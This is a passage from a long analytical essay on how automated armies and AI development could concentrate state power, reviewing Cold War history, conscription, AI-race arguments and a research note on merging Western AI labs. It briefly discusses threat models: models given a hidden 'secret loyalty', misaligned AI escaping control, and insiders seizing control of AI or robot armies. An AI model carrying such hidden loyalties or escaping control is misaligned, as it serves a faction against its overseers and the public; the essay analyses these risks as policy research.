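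Lieberman concludes that American military capacity has often threatened democracy, with two main exceptions. After the Civil War, federal troops enforced the rights of Black men in the South, and in the 1950s and 1960s they protected Black students and civil rights marchers. He also cites the political scientists Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith, who argue that substantial progress towards racial equality came only after large wars in which the country needed Black Americans to take part. If they are right, a powerful army does little for citizens by itself, and they gain when the state needs their help.

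The strikers' experience also suggests that soldiers refuse orders less often than people who count on this check might hope. But a president who gave such orders had to consider that troops might refuse, and in a large enough crisis some might have. With machines that always obeyed, a president wouldn't have to consider that. The machines could also protect students from a mob as effectively as soldiers did in 1957, if their commander wanted them to.

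### What AI would change

In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), Moritz von Knebel, a researcher at the Forethought Foundation in Oxford, applies this history to AI. He reviews theories of why democracies arose and lasted. He thinks elites shared power partly because they needed large armies of willing citizens, and partly because industry needed educated workers. Widespread automation could remove both reasons. An elite that no longer needed people in its factories or army might come to see elections as a burden with no benefit.

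Von Knebel also cites research finding that countries become about 20 percent richer per person after they democratize, and democracies have tended to win their wars. A government with a dangerous rival has therefore had a practical reason to stay democratic. He fears that AI will help dictatorships catch up, for instance by processing more information than Soviet planners could. One of the main claims that advocates of dispersed power dispute is that open societies would lose their advantage. His paper reviews other people's work and contains no new test. He acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to offer many cases, and that many other things changed at the same time.

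Von Knebel thinks some protections might survive. Governments might still need citizens' taxes to pay for wars. Cheap autonomous weapons might also spread to ordinary people and make them harder to suppress, although this would arm terrorists as well.

In *Democracy and Robots*, Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, says a government will use force to take wealth from its people only if overcoming their resistance costs less than it can take. He argues that in modern times labour became more expensive and repression less profitable, which encouraged both democracy and the end of empires. Automated armies and police could reverse this by making force cheap again, abroad and at home.

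Gartzke makes an exception for knowledge work. It is harder for a ruler to force people to invent something than to dig a ditch, so an economy that relies on experts has to reward them. This exception lasts only as long as the economy needs human experts. AI that could do most research would weaken scientists' position, just as drones weaken that of infantry.

He also doubts that robots would make war painless. The side that loses its machines may still refuse to surrender, and the winner would then have a reason to attack civilians. Citizens might therefore remain in danger while losing the leverage they once had as soldiers.

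A ruler who replaced soldiers with robots might no longer fear mutiny, but would still have to fear anyone who could change the robots' software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that an insider, a foreign hacker or someone at the company that built a robot army could take control of it.

### An illustration with numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how the bargain could shrink. A state needs 100 units of military strength to hold off its rival. Machines supply 10, and citizens must supply the other 90. If they refuse, the ruler can hire mercenaries or force people to serve, at a cost of 3 per unit, or 270 in all. Giving citizens the vote would cost the ruler 120, because they would vote for more spending on themselves. The ruler saves 150 by granting it.

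Now suppose that machines supply 90 units. Citizens supply the other 10, which the ruler can replace for 30. Granting the vote still costs 120, because citizens would vote for the same benefits even though they contribute less. The ruler would do better to pay high salaries to the few people the army needs. Leaving taxes aside, the vote stops being worth granting once machines supply more than 60 units.

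A ruler who depends on citizens for taxes may still gain by granting them the vote. Suppose citizens pay 200 in taxes, and half of this would disappear if they resisted through evasion, strikes or emigration. Their cooperation is then worth another 100 to the ruler. Even when machines supply 90 units of strength, citizens' cooperation is worth 130 in total, slightly more than the ruler loses by granting the vote. But if AI companies come to pay 160 of the 200, resistance by citizens would cost the ruler only 20, and the vote would no longer be worth granting.

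| | Machines supply 10; citizens pay the taxes | Machines supply 90; citizens pay the taxes | Machines supply 90; AI companies pay most taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing citizens' service | 270 | 30 | 30 |
| Taxes lost if citizens resist | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Value of their cooperation | 370 | 130 | 50 |
| Cost to the ruler of the vote | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Worth granting? | Yes | Barely | No |

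Automation might at first make taxpayers more important, because machines cost money. For example, if a state needed 300 units of revenue from its citizens to pay for drones and data centres, and resistance halved what it could collect, it would lose 150. The danger comes later, if AI produces most of the country's wealth and the government can collect its share from a few large companies rather than from its citizens.

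*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares this future to countries that depend on oil revenue. It warns that governments that earned most of their money by taxing AI would lose their incentive to look after their people. The paper exaggerates in claiming that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both countries are rich by world standards. Von Knebel notes that the Gulf monarchies provide services to keep their citizens' support. But those citizens have little power over their governments, and a country that depended on AI revenue could treat its people the same way. The paper's proposed tax does not solve this, because it would also let the government depend less on workers. The tax would help citizens most if they won lasting control over the money while the government still needed them.

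The example also assumes that the ruler can replace the last ten units as easily as the others. If those units came from the only people able to repair the machines, those people could demand a great deal. But they would be bargaining for themselves, and might settle for high pay without demanding rights for anyone else.

Finally, taking the vote away from people is different from refusing to grant it. In the last column of the table, a ruler who keeps elections is worse off by 70. Abolishing them benefits the ruler only if the resulting losses are smaller than that, and courts, protests and officials who refuse to cooperate can all increase those losses. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. Ticchi and Vindigni's model does not predict that they would, because in the model the vote is permanent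 once the elite has granted it. The two countries' record shows that rights can last for half a century after one reason for granting them has gone. It does not show what would happen if the need for citizens as workers and taxpayers disappeared too, because both countries still had that need.

### Whom an automated army still needs

In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade used armed ground robots and drones to overrun Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi and clear mines, with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. In the Palladium essay *War by Other Means*, Severini (2026) sees this attack as part of a shift in the source of state power from citizens to the companies that make the machines. He argues that deserters and draft dodgers can deny a government the use of force, but that they no longer matter once robots do most of the fighting.

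But soldiers piloted the machines at Lyptsi remotely, and Severini acknowledges that humans still predominate on the battlefield. Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* that a shortage of skilled pilots limited how many drones an army could use at once. The military analyst Michael Kofman, whom Smith quotes, reported that Ukraine had very little infantry near the front, and that a growing share of its casualties were drone operators and supply troops. So Ukraine still depends on people, but more of them need technical training. Smith expects autonomous drones to remove much of this dependence, and both sides in Ukraine have already fielded some.

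How quickly an army automates also depends on how many people its government can spare. Ukraine is fighting a country with more than three times its population, so even a mediocre robot is worth having if it saves a soldier. Severini thinks Russia, which has more men to mobilize and less access to advanced electronics, may choose to automate more slowly. So rivalry may speed up automation most in the countries with the fewest people to spare.

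Bradley Craycraft, a US Army major, argues in *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that even before AI, the volunteer army and long-range strikes had begun to separate American voters from the burdens of war. He fears that autonomous weapons will complete the separation and let politicians fight indefinitely without much public objection. Citizens would then lose control over foreign policy even if they all kept the vote.

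For now, the companies have gained some of the leverage that citizens are losing. Google left Project Maven, a military AI programme, in 2018 after its employees protested. Severini also describes how SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled during the recent Iran war over the subscription that controlled unmanned weapons, which doubled the cost of each drone. He doubts that nationalization would free the government from this dependence, because skilled staff could leave, taking their ability to innovate with them.

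But one company's refusal may achieve little when others can take its place, as Palantir did after Google left Maven. The US military also kept using Anthropic's Claude model in its strikes on Iran despite its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. The staff's leverage would shrink too if AI took over most AI research, as Aschenbrenner expects. And a company that does restrain the government acts for its owners or employees, who have no duty to represent ordinary citizens, though their interests may sometimes match.

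### Winning the race and losing democracy

All this could happen gradually, without superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe a faster route. They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that if these assumptions hold, a race would be extremely dangerous. A rival might attack before the project was finished, or the developers might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if the developers kept control, they would gain enormous power over their own country.

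They argue that if a system could defeat China's armed forces, whoever controlled it could probably also overpower the American army, police and intelligence agencies. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), an article adapted from the paper, asks how Congress could oversee an agency with such a system, or how courts could enforce rulings against it. The haste and secrecy of a race would make oversight and enforcement harder.

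This argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to race in order to save democracy, but military superiority abroad does not necessarily bring control at home. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it kept holding elections. Superintelligence would be more dangerous because, unlike a warhead, it would also be useful for governing. Even then, much would depend on whether one person could command it alone or several independent bodies had to agree. Katzke and Futerman show that a successful project could destroy democracy, but they conclude too quickly that it probably would.

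Supporters of a race can also answer that losing might be worse, because a Chinese superintelligence could threaten American democracy from outside. Katzke and Futerman reply that the two governments could instead avoid a race if each could check what the other was doing. They think superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each country would rather hold back as long as it believes the other is holding back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint also rests partly on the risk of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites them, warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

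Katzke and Futerman believe such checks are feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful if companies build superintelligence by improving the models they sell to the public, in the same data centres. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, but they might struggle to tell a large commercial project from a military one.

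Treating each country as a single rational actor also obscures how its leaders' interests can differ from its citizens'. War and loss of control would threaten presidents and party leaders along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to hold back. Concentration of power is different, because the people who decide whether to race may expect to end up with that power. China's leaders, who already face few domestic checks, would have even less reason to see it as a drawback. The danger to democracy therefore gives mainly citizens a reason to want restraint, and they can press for it most effectively while their government still needs their work and taxes.

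## The case that dispersed power competes better

The United States spent more than forty years in an armed rivalry with the Soviet Union, and at the start many Americans feared that they would lose their freedom in the effort. Yet the country kept its elections, its private arms makers and much of its distrust of Washington, and the Soviet Union collapsed. People who want control of AI to stay dispersed draw two lessons from this. The first, that rivalry need not centralize power at home, has stronger support than the second, that a country may compete better because its power is dispersed.

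### The garrison state that America avoided

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described a possible future in which soldiers, the "specialists on violence", would replace businessmen as the most powerful group. Bombers were an important reason, because when an air raid can kill factory workers as easily as infantry, the whole nation becomes part of the war effort and its rulers judge every social change by its effect on fighting strength. The officers in charge would have to learn management and public relations, because modern factories are easy to sabotage and depend on their workers' morale.

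Lasswell expected such a state to suppress rival parties, replace elections with plebiscites and reduce any surviving assembly to a ceremony, while its leaders kept praising democracy. Everyone would have a duty to work. Rulers would even out incomes somewhat to keep up morale and use war scares to keep people willing to forgo consumer goods. He also anticipated part of the fear about robots, writing that machines were making unskilled labour less valuable in factories and in war, so the state would treat unskilled workers with less consideration.

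He called this future probable but not inevitable, and he wanted scholars who cared about democracy to study it while they still could. He also distinguished it from the sweeping but temporary authority that armies receive in an emergency. The Cold War was a good test of his idea because the emergency lasted for decades.

Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, accepts that war built strong states in Europe and asks why the same pressure did not build a much stronger one in America. He studied the years from 1945 to about 1961, when the government settled how it would raise money and soldiers and how it would steer arms production, military research and the industries that supported them. In each of these five areas, he looked for the main alternatives with serious support at the time. All of them would have demanded more of society and given the federal government more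 power. According to the Claremont Review of Books, they included central planning of industry and public production of weapons.

Friedberg gives most of the credit to American institutions and ideas. The Constitution divides power between the president and Congress, so anyone who wanted a stronger state had to get past many people who could block it. Distrust of central power was also so widespread that calling a proposal "statist" could hurt it. Officials often shared this distrust, and some of the highest were among the firmest opponents of a stronger state, whereas national leaders elsewhere have usually been eager to build one. Friedberg notes that many southern Democrats who wanted a weaker federal government were also racists.

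The limits on conscription were real but are easy to exaggerate. The United States drafted 471,806 men in 1953, the last year of the Korean War, and 86,602 in 1960, according to the Selective Service System's *Induction Statistics*. In *Fortress America*, his Washington Examiner review of Friedberg's book, Victor Davis Hanson writes that the share of eligible young men drafted fell from 6 percent to less than 0.5 percent over the same years. That share fell much more steeply than the number of draftees, so the two percentages may rest on different definitions of eligible men. The draft also supplied only some of the country's soldiers, and the country remained substantially mobilized. Kuziemko, Onorato and Naidu (2026), in *The Cold War and the U.S. Labor Market*, calculate that 24.6 percent of men aged 18 to 24 were on active duty at any given time in the 1950s, compared with 4.2 percent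 in the 1990s.

The defence budget also grew, from $13 billion in 1950 to $47 billion in 1961, when it was half of the federal budget and almost 10 percent of national output, according to Macmillan's textbook chart *National Defense Spending, 1940–1965*. Hanson says that defence stayed below 10 percent of output throughout the 1950s and 1960s, apart from spikes such as the Korean War, and that presidents cut taxes as often as they raised them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Percentages of Reality* puts the share higher in the 1950s, at about 12 percent. Even on the lower estimate, this was a heavy burden for a country that was at peace for most of those years. Friedberg claims only that the burden could have been much heavier, and that many influential people thought it had to be.

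The government bought a growing share of its weapons from private firms instead of making them in its own arsenals and navy yards. Hanson's examples include the M-16 rifle and the Pershing missile. Universities and private laboratories competed for research contracts. Friedberg thinks this restraint kept the American economy vigorous and inventive, which helped the country outlast the Soviet Union, where nearly everything was run from the centre.

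Nuclear weapons might explain the restraint just as well. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that they allowed even a weak government to have the most formidable forces in the world. Friedberg replies that officials considered other responses to the bomb that would have required a far stronger state, and that the Soviet Union responded to the same technology very differently. This shows that the bomb did not force the United States to be restrained, but it may still have made restraint easier by reducing the need for a huge army. AI might not do the same, because more AI requires more chips, data centres and power stations.

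Other historians see less restraint. The Claremont reviewer quotes Michael Hogan, who describes high taxes, military influence in civilian affairs and an increasingly imperial presidency. Friedberg calls this kind of account incomplete, because the state could have grown much more. But the two historians are partly describing different kinds of centralization. The country kept many arms makers and research laboratories, while the national government, especially the president, gained power.

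It is also hard to tell from one rivalry whether restraint helped the United States to win, especially since the Soviet Union was poorer as well as more centralized. The Claremont reviewer suggests that more American pressure in the 1940s and 1950s might have ended the Cold War much earlier, and that the limits on defence spending would have looked stingy if war had broken out. Friedberg thinks that the most determined opponents of state power could have caused a catastrophe if they had got their way, since many of them wanted to withdraw from the world. His evidence supports a strong state that other institutions could restrain, rather than a weak state.

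### One Western AI project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if the Western labs merged. Forethought, the research group where von Knebel works, describes it as a rough research note, but it is one of the more careful comparisons of merging the labs and keeping them separate.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies down without merging them. Competition also benefits safety, because companies look for faults in their rivals' systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible. They also have a reason to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

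The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power should speed up the American effort and lengthen its lead, which would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous moment. But one large project would probably be more bureaucratic and might be less inventive. China might merge its own labs in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Forethought points out that a government that had merged the labs to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, however large its lead.

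A single project would have fewer security systems for spies to break into and more money to spend on each. It would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might begin earlier, before its security was ready. If it grew larger than all the separate labs combined, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than they had. Forethought thinks the weights would be harder to steal, but that China would also put more effort into stealing them. Merging the labs might therefore do more to keep dangerous models from terrorists and small states than from China, which supporters of a merger worry about most. Forethought also sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several labs.

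Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A project without competitors could keep its best systems to itself, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive, which gives other people access to advanced AI. Fewer outside experts could notice if someone had given the models a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The project would also probably be closer to the government than any one of several labs would be, because a single president would have to deal with all of those labs.

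Congress could try to limit these dangers, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought objects that governments can reverse such policies, while a company with competitors has to keep serving customers or go out of business. Forethought has also seen no plan that would clearly stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it became powerful enough.

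Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Its researchers would be more favourable if it turned out that the government could secure one project but not several, or that regulation could not restrain racing between companies. They might also change their minds if China proved unable to keep up with a merged American effort, perhaps for lack of chips, or if someone designed convincing safeguards against a coup from inside the project.

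The case against a merger also depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10 percent, which is lower than many estimates. Someone who put it at 50 percent could accept most of the analysis and still want a merger, if they thought it would allow more time to solve the problem. They could agree that a merger concentrates power but consider misaligned AI the greater danger.

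Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of labs. A merged project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could stay separate but need a central body's permission before training a much more capable model. Both designs would centralize some decisions and leave others dispersed.

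### Whether a merger is coming anyway

Forethought disputes Aschenbrenner's belief that a government-led project is inevitable, though it accepts that if it were, opponents would do better to help design it. It considers three reasons people expect such a project: the rising cost of training, the chance that one lab will pull far ahead, and the government's interest in national security.

Rising costs would reduce the number of labs, but not necessarily to one. Suppose that training a leading model costs $100 billion and AI sales total $250 billion. Two labs that split the sales equally would each take in $125 billion, enough to cover their costs. Three labs would each take in about $83 billion and lose money. Two labs can cover their costs as long as total sales are at least twice the cost of training one model. This assumes that two labs take in as much together as one would alone. If they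 cut prices to win each other's customers, total sales might fall too low to support both. Forethought adds that competition might increase innovation enough to justify the extra cost, and that antitrust law puts strong pressure on monopolies.

A leading lab might also use AI to speed up its own research until nobody could catch it. To guard against this, Forethought suggests outside oversight of the leader and cheap access for everyone to models nearly as good as its best. It also suggests making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. These measures could keep several labs in the race, but they need a government strong enough to impose them on what might be the most powerful company in the world. They would also put more copies of advanced models within reach of spies.

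Governments will almost certainly want a large role in AI development for reasons of national security. Forethought notes that they can have this role through defence contracts and partnerships with companies, without a merger. It also acknowledges that it doesn't know in detail what US officials are planning, and that it may become easier to judge with time whether a merger is inevitable.

### How a rival might react

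A rival can respond to centralization by speeding up its own work, but advocates of central control tend to treat the rival's speed as fixed. Suppose the United States is 24 months from superintelligence and China is 36 months away, an American lead of 12 months. If the United States merges its labs and cuts its time to 18 months, its lead grows to 18. If China then merges its own labs and cuts its time to 30 months, the lead is 12 months again, and both countries have six fewer months to learn how to control what they are building. If China saves nine months instead of six, the American lead falls to nine months, shorter than before the merger. Sabotage of an American data centre could have the same effect.

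These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strongly China would react. The United States would lose little by merging its labs first if China's leaders were going to merge theirs anyway, but it could lose more if CNAS is right that Beijing has not yet made AGI its guiding aim.

China might also be better than the United States at a race between two central projects. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that AI progress depends on huge investments in computing, data centres and energy, and that China excels at projects of this kind. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States. American limits on chip exports hold China back, but it can partly make up for them by using more older chips and using the chips it has more efficiently.

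Chessen, a former diplomat now at RAND, and Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expect the winner to be the country that puts AI to best use across its economy. They reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that wins just by existing. Widespread use requires ordinary people to trust AI, and secrecy would make that harder. They write that nuclear power caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost the public's trust, partly because people associated it with the bomb.

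Rather than leave AI to the market, they want a large federal programme modelled on Apollo, the public, civilian effort to reach the moon. It would pay for energy, safety research, education and technical approaches that companies neglect. They note that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or about $100 billion today. They also prefer federal rules on AI to a patchwork of state ones. This plan would keep AI research open and varied, but it would also give the national government more money and shift authority to it from the states.

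Winning the race would not stop other countries from reacting. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what a country would do with a lead of a year or two once it had AGI. Its success would prove to everyone else that AGI was possible and give them an urgent reason to copy it. The essay compares this with the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union immediately wanted once the United States had built one. The winner could attack foreign projects, share the technology, or enjoy fast growth until the others caught up. Supporters of a race can answer that they would use the lead to make AI safe or to bargain from strength, but those plans would have to work quickly, and a future government would have to follow them.

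A rival that cannot keep up may decide to sabotage the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that a country that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and may endanger everyone if it doesn't. Its rivals have reason to stop it in either case, and the threat of a cyberattack might be enough to deter it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) repeats, in reply to critics, that no superpower would stand by while another turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

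Katzke and Futerman add that a country could avoid this danger only in unusual circumstances, where its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves. Supporters of a race usually assume that other governments do understand the stakes, a project of this size would be hard to hide, and if a rival expected to win, the United States could not be sure of victory. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, hoping that neither side would let it become a nuclear war.

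Better security could make the stand-off more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. A heavily guarded government site is meant to provide that resistance. It would protect the weights from theft but leave a frightened rival with fewer ways to respond short of war.

This argument counts against any attempt to dominate the world through AI, including one by private companies. If OpenAI were about to build superintelligence, Beijing would have little reason to care whether the US government owned the company. Dispersed labs would be harder to disable at once, but a hostile state might find it harder to negotiate limits with several companies than with one government project. Spreading development across several labs mainly offers a way to make progress without announcing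 a national race, and that helps only if the companies and their government are not actually trying to win one.

### The market-liberal case

In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Adam Thierer argues that government control would slow innovation and so weaken the United States against its rivals. Nobody knows in advance which AI designs or companies will succeed. In a market, many people can try, and the results show what works. Most of the public had not heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. Officials with a stake in the industry would have to choose which firms and methods to support, and companies would put more effort into pleasing them. In Thierer's view, if the United States copied the centralized methods of authoritarian governments, it would give up the private investment and openness that put it ahead.

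Thierer's best example of regulators losing their independence is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control American airline routes and fares. President Carter chose the economist Alfred Kahn to help reform it, but Kahn concluded that the board was protecting the airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. Thierer also worries about free speech. The Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. A government with similar influence over an AI company could press it to change its models' answers on political questions.

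A later R Street Institute article on government stakes in companies offers evidence from Europe. Deutsche Telekom, in which the German state kept a large share, protected its old copper network while Germany fell behind in broadband. France spent about $1.3 billion on extra Renault shares in 2015 to overrule the company's board on voting rights. After Airbus's A380 airliner ran more than two years late, French and German leaders bargained over which country's workers would lose their jobs.

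Airbus is the closest of these cases to a race with a foreign rival, and it is the one where state support succeeded. European governments created it because private firms had not produced a competitor to the American aircraft industry, and it became one. R Street acknowledges that the results were mixed but argues, plausibly, that AI needs faster experiments and more tolerance of risk than aircraft do. Still, three examples chosen to illustrate a danger cannot show how often state support fails. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* gives a different list, crediting American public institutions with major advances in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power.

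The Cold War doesn't settle this dispute in R Street's favour either. Private contractors did much of the work, but the government paid for it and decided what it wanted. That record supports competition among suppliers much more than it supports leaving the direction of a strategic technology to the market.

### When contractors concentrate power

Private suppliers disperse power only if there are enough of them and they are able to refuse the government. The Pentagon spent decades preserving competition among giant contractors, each with a few billion dollars of business a year. According to The American Prospect (2001), it let them merge after the Cold War and even subsidized the mergers, which produced companies such as Lockheed Martin, with $30 billion a year. Hanson asks how private such firms are, when they depend on government research contracts and hire former officers to sell their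 products. ProMarket compares the whole American military apparatus to a socialist planned economy. By 1960, the apparatus used resources roughly equal to the output of the world's seventh-largest economy.

A few AI labs could end up in the same position, competing with one another but all needing government contracts, scarce electricity and permission to sell abroad. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* warns that public and private decisions become hard to tell apart when Washington is at once a company's customer, regulator, subsidizer and shareholder. A president could then direct the industry by rewarding cooperative labs and denying the others what they need, without merging any of them.

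Spreading contracts across the country can also weaken opposition to the state's military plans. Kuziemko and colleagues found that people in states with more military procurement per person were more likely to support the wars in Korea and Vietnam. The money reduced inequality and created factory jobs, so voters had good reasons to like it, but it also gave many of them an interest in continuing the rivalry. If AI data centres and weapons factories had the same effect, some citizens who might have restrained the government would have a reason not to.

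The restraints Friedberg describes can also lapse. He calls the American strategy and the measures that supported it "matters of choice", which neither the Soviet threat nor nuclear weapons dictated. By his account, the constraints on government grew too weak in the 1960s, and this damaged foreign policy, the economy and social cohesion. The draft took 382,010 men in 1966, more than four times as many as in 1960. President Eisenhower, who had resisted many demands for a larger military, warned in his farewell address in January 1961 against the unwarranted influence of the "military-industrial complex", the combination of a huge military and a large arms industry.

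Some of these restraints are in the Constitution and hard to remove. Others depended on officials who thought a larger state was wrong, and their successors may not agree. By R Street's count, the Trump administration acquired stakes in a dozen companies in about a year. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, has proposed that the government own half of the leading AI firms, and R Street describes Trump as an ally of the idea. OpenAI has offered the government a 5 percent stake. Congress can still block such plans, as it blocked many in the 1950s, but only if enough members object.

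## Whether rivalry short of war has centralized states

Most of the evidence for the bellicist thesis comes from countries that fought each other. The United States and China compete over AI without fighting, so this evidence applies to them only if the threat of a rival can centralize a state without war. Researchers have tested this mainly by measuring how much tax a government collects and how many actors can block its leader's decisions. The answer seems to depend on the kind of threat, how divided the country is and who pays for the contest.

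### Rivalry and taxes

Governments in twentieth-century Latin America often had long-standing foreign enemies but seldom fought them. *War, Rivalry, and State Building in Latin America* (Thies 2005) therefore used rivalry rather than war to explain how states there developed. A common measure in this research is taxes as a share of national output. Wars between South American states did not significantly affect how much governments could extract, and civil wars reduced it. Lasting, threatening rivalries increased it, according to a summary of Thies's work in *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar 2016). Thies found similar effects in Central America and, from 1975 to 2000, in sub-Saharan Africa.

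This is the most direct support for the idea that the threat of war is enough to centralize a state. A long rivalry may even centralize a state more than a short war does, because the government can't wait for the danger to pass. But higher taxes are not evidence that the executive gained power over the legislature.

*Rebels, Rivals, and Post-colonial State-building*, a study of 72 developing countries between 1972 and 2002, provides contrary evidence. Tax revenue fell when governments responded to rival states, but their ability to collect revenue rose when they fought rebels who operated across borders. The results may differ from Thies's partly because the study counts military actions and Thies counts rivalries. The study also suggests that a potential foreign enemy strengthens a state less than one already attacking it.

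Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar think that allies and the form of government explain much of the variation. They compared taxes per person between 1820 and 2006 with the combined strength of each country's rivals, measured by an index of population, industry, soldiers and military spending. Their main analysis covers 4,900 cases, each a country in one year. In their simplest model for the years after 1945, a country without allies collected about $223 more in taxes per person, in 1990 dollars, if its rivals held a tenth of the world's strength. The effect disappeared once its allies held about 31 percent, and above that, stronger rivals went with lower taxes. Among countries with strong allies, democracies taxed less as their rivals grew stronger, and autocracies taxed more.

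Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar call these results preliminary because the margins of error varied widely with the method. If the results hold up, competition with China should raise American taxes less than the bellicist thesis suggests, since the United States is a democracy with rich allies.

### Threats to territory

A threat could also weaken checks and balances without leading the state to raise any money. In *Outside-In*, Gibler (2010) describes how this might happen. A serious threat first gives opposition parties a strong reason to support the leader, even in countries that are not democracies. The leader then uses this support to reduce the number of veto players, the institutions or parties that must agree to a change of policy. Gibler (2012) treats the process as a bargain between leader and opposition in which a foreign threat strengthens the leader's position.

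Suppose a neighbour claims one of a country's provinces. The opposition would normally resist a bill that stops the upper house from blocking the government, but it votes for the bill because it fears looking disloyal. Years later the neighbour drops its claim, but the upper house still cannot block the government, even on policies that have nothing to do with the province.

This would shift power from the legislature to the executive. However, Gibler counts a threat as serious only if another state challenges a country's home territory, and he argues that such disputes differ fundamentally from other international conflicts. Karreth, Tir and Gibler, in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, add that even a latent threat can encourage countries to concentrate authority in the executive and keep large land armies, which increases leaders' power at home and weakens democratic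 institutions. Gibler and Miller (2014), in *External territorial threat, state capacity, and civil war*, argue that people who want security usually provide the resources for a bigger army willingly.

China's claim to Taiwan is the only dispute over home territory in the American-Chinese rivalry over AI, so Gibler's theory gives more reason to expect a stronger executive in Taiwan than in the United States. That could change if Americans came to believe that a rival's AI might disarm or paralyse their country, because the danger would then seem as close as an invasion. Nobody has shown that voters respond to such a danger as they do to an army on the border.

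In *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion*, Weeks (2014) argues that danger from abroad is more likely to make people value order more and freedom less in countries that are not democracies, where leaders have more room to exaggerate threats. Leaders' influence over threats is also a reason for caution about Gibler's theory, because cause and effect may run both ways. A leader who wants fewer checks has a motive to start a territorial dispute or keep one alive.

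Another objection is that conquest has become very rare. Since the Second World War, international norms have protected borders, and few states have disappeared. A government that expects its country to survive even a lost war has less reason to reorganize society, and its domestic opponents have less reason to give way. Supporters of an AI race believe that superintelligence would make total defeat possible again. If governments share that belief, they may centralize power whether or not it is true.

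### Why the same threat strengthens one state and breaks another

Even in early modern Europe, where conquest was common, danger did not strengthen every state. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, explain why with a model of two rulers who each decide how far to centralize tax collection. Centralizing is costly, because the ruler has to buy off or fight local power-holders. If war comes, the winner takes the revenue of both countries. When the two rulers are equally matched, each raises

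*R* = *R*₀ [1 + θ(λ − 3)/4]

Here *R*₀ is the revenue the ruler would raise with no threat of war, θ is the probability of war, and λ measures how much money matters on the battlefield. If λ is 1, a ruler with twice the enemy's revenue has 2 to 1 odds of winning, other things being equal. If λ is 5, the odds are 32 to 1.

If the chance of war is 40 percent and λ is 1, each ruler raises a fifth less money than in a peaceful world, because an enemy may well capture whatever the ruler builds and extra money does little to prevent it. If λ is 5, each raises a fifth more, because falling behind makes defeat almost certain. The same risk of war can therefore shrink or enlarge a state, depending on the technology of war.

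As money becomes more important, the ruler of a cohesive country invests in central taxation. The ruler of a divided country finds this harder and has poor odds of success, so may sensibly drop out of the competition.

Gennaioli and Voth compared these predictions with data on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. War became far more expensive in these centuries, partly because rulers began to keep drilled standing armies. Over the whole period, an increase of one standard deviation in the richer side's revenue advantage raised its chance of winning from 54.5 to 62.8 percent. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and afterwards it was up to three times as likely to win as the poorer side. The change over time is less certain than the overall effect, because only 38 battles from before 1650 had enough data for the full estimate.

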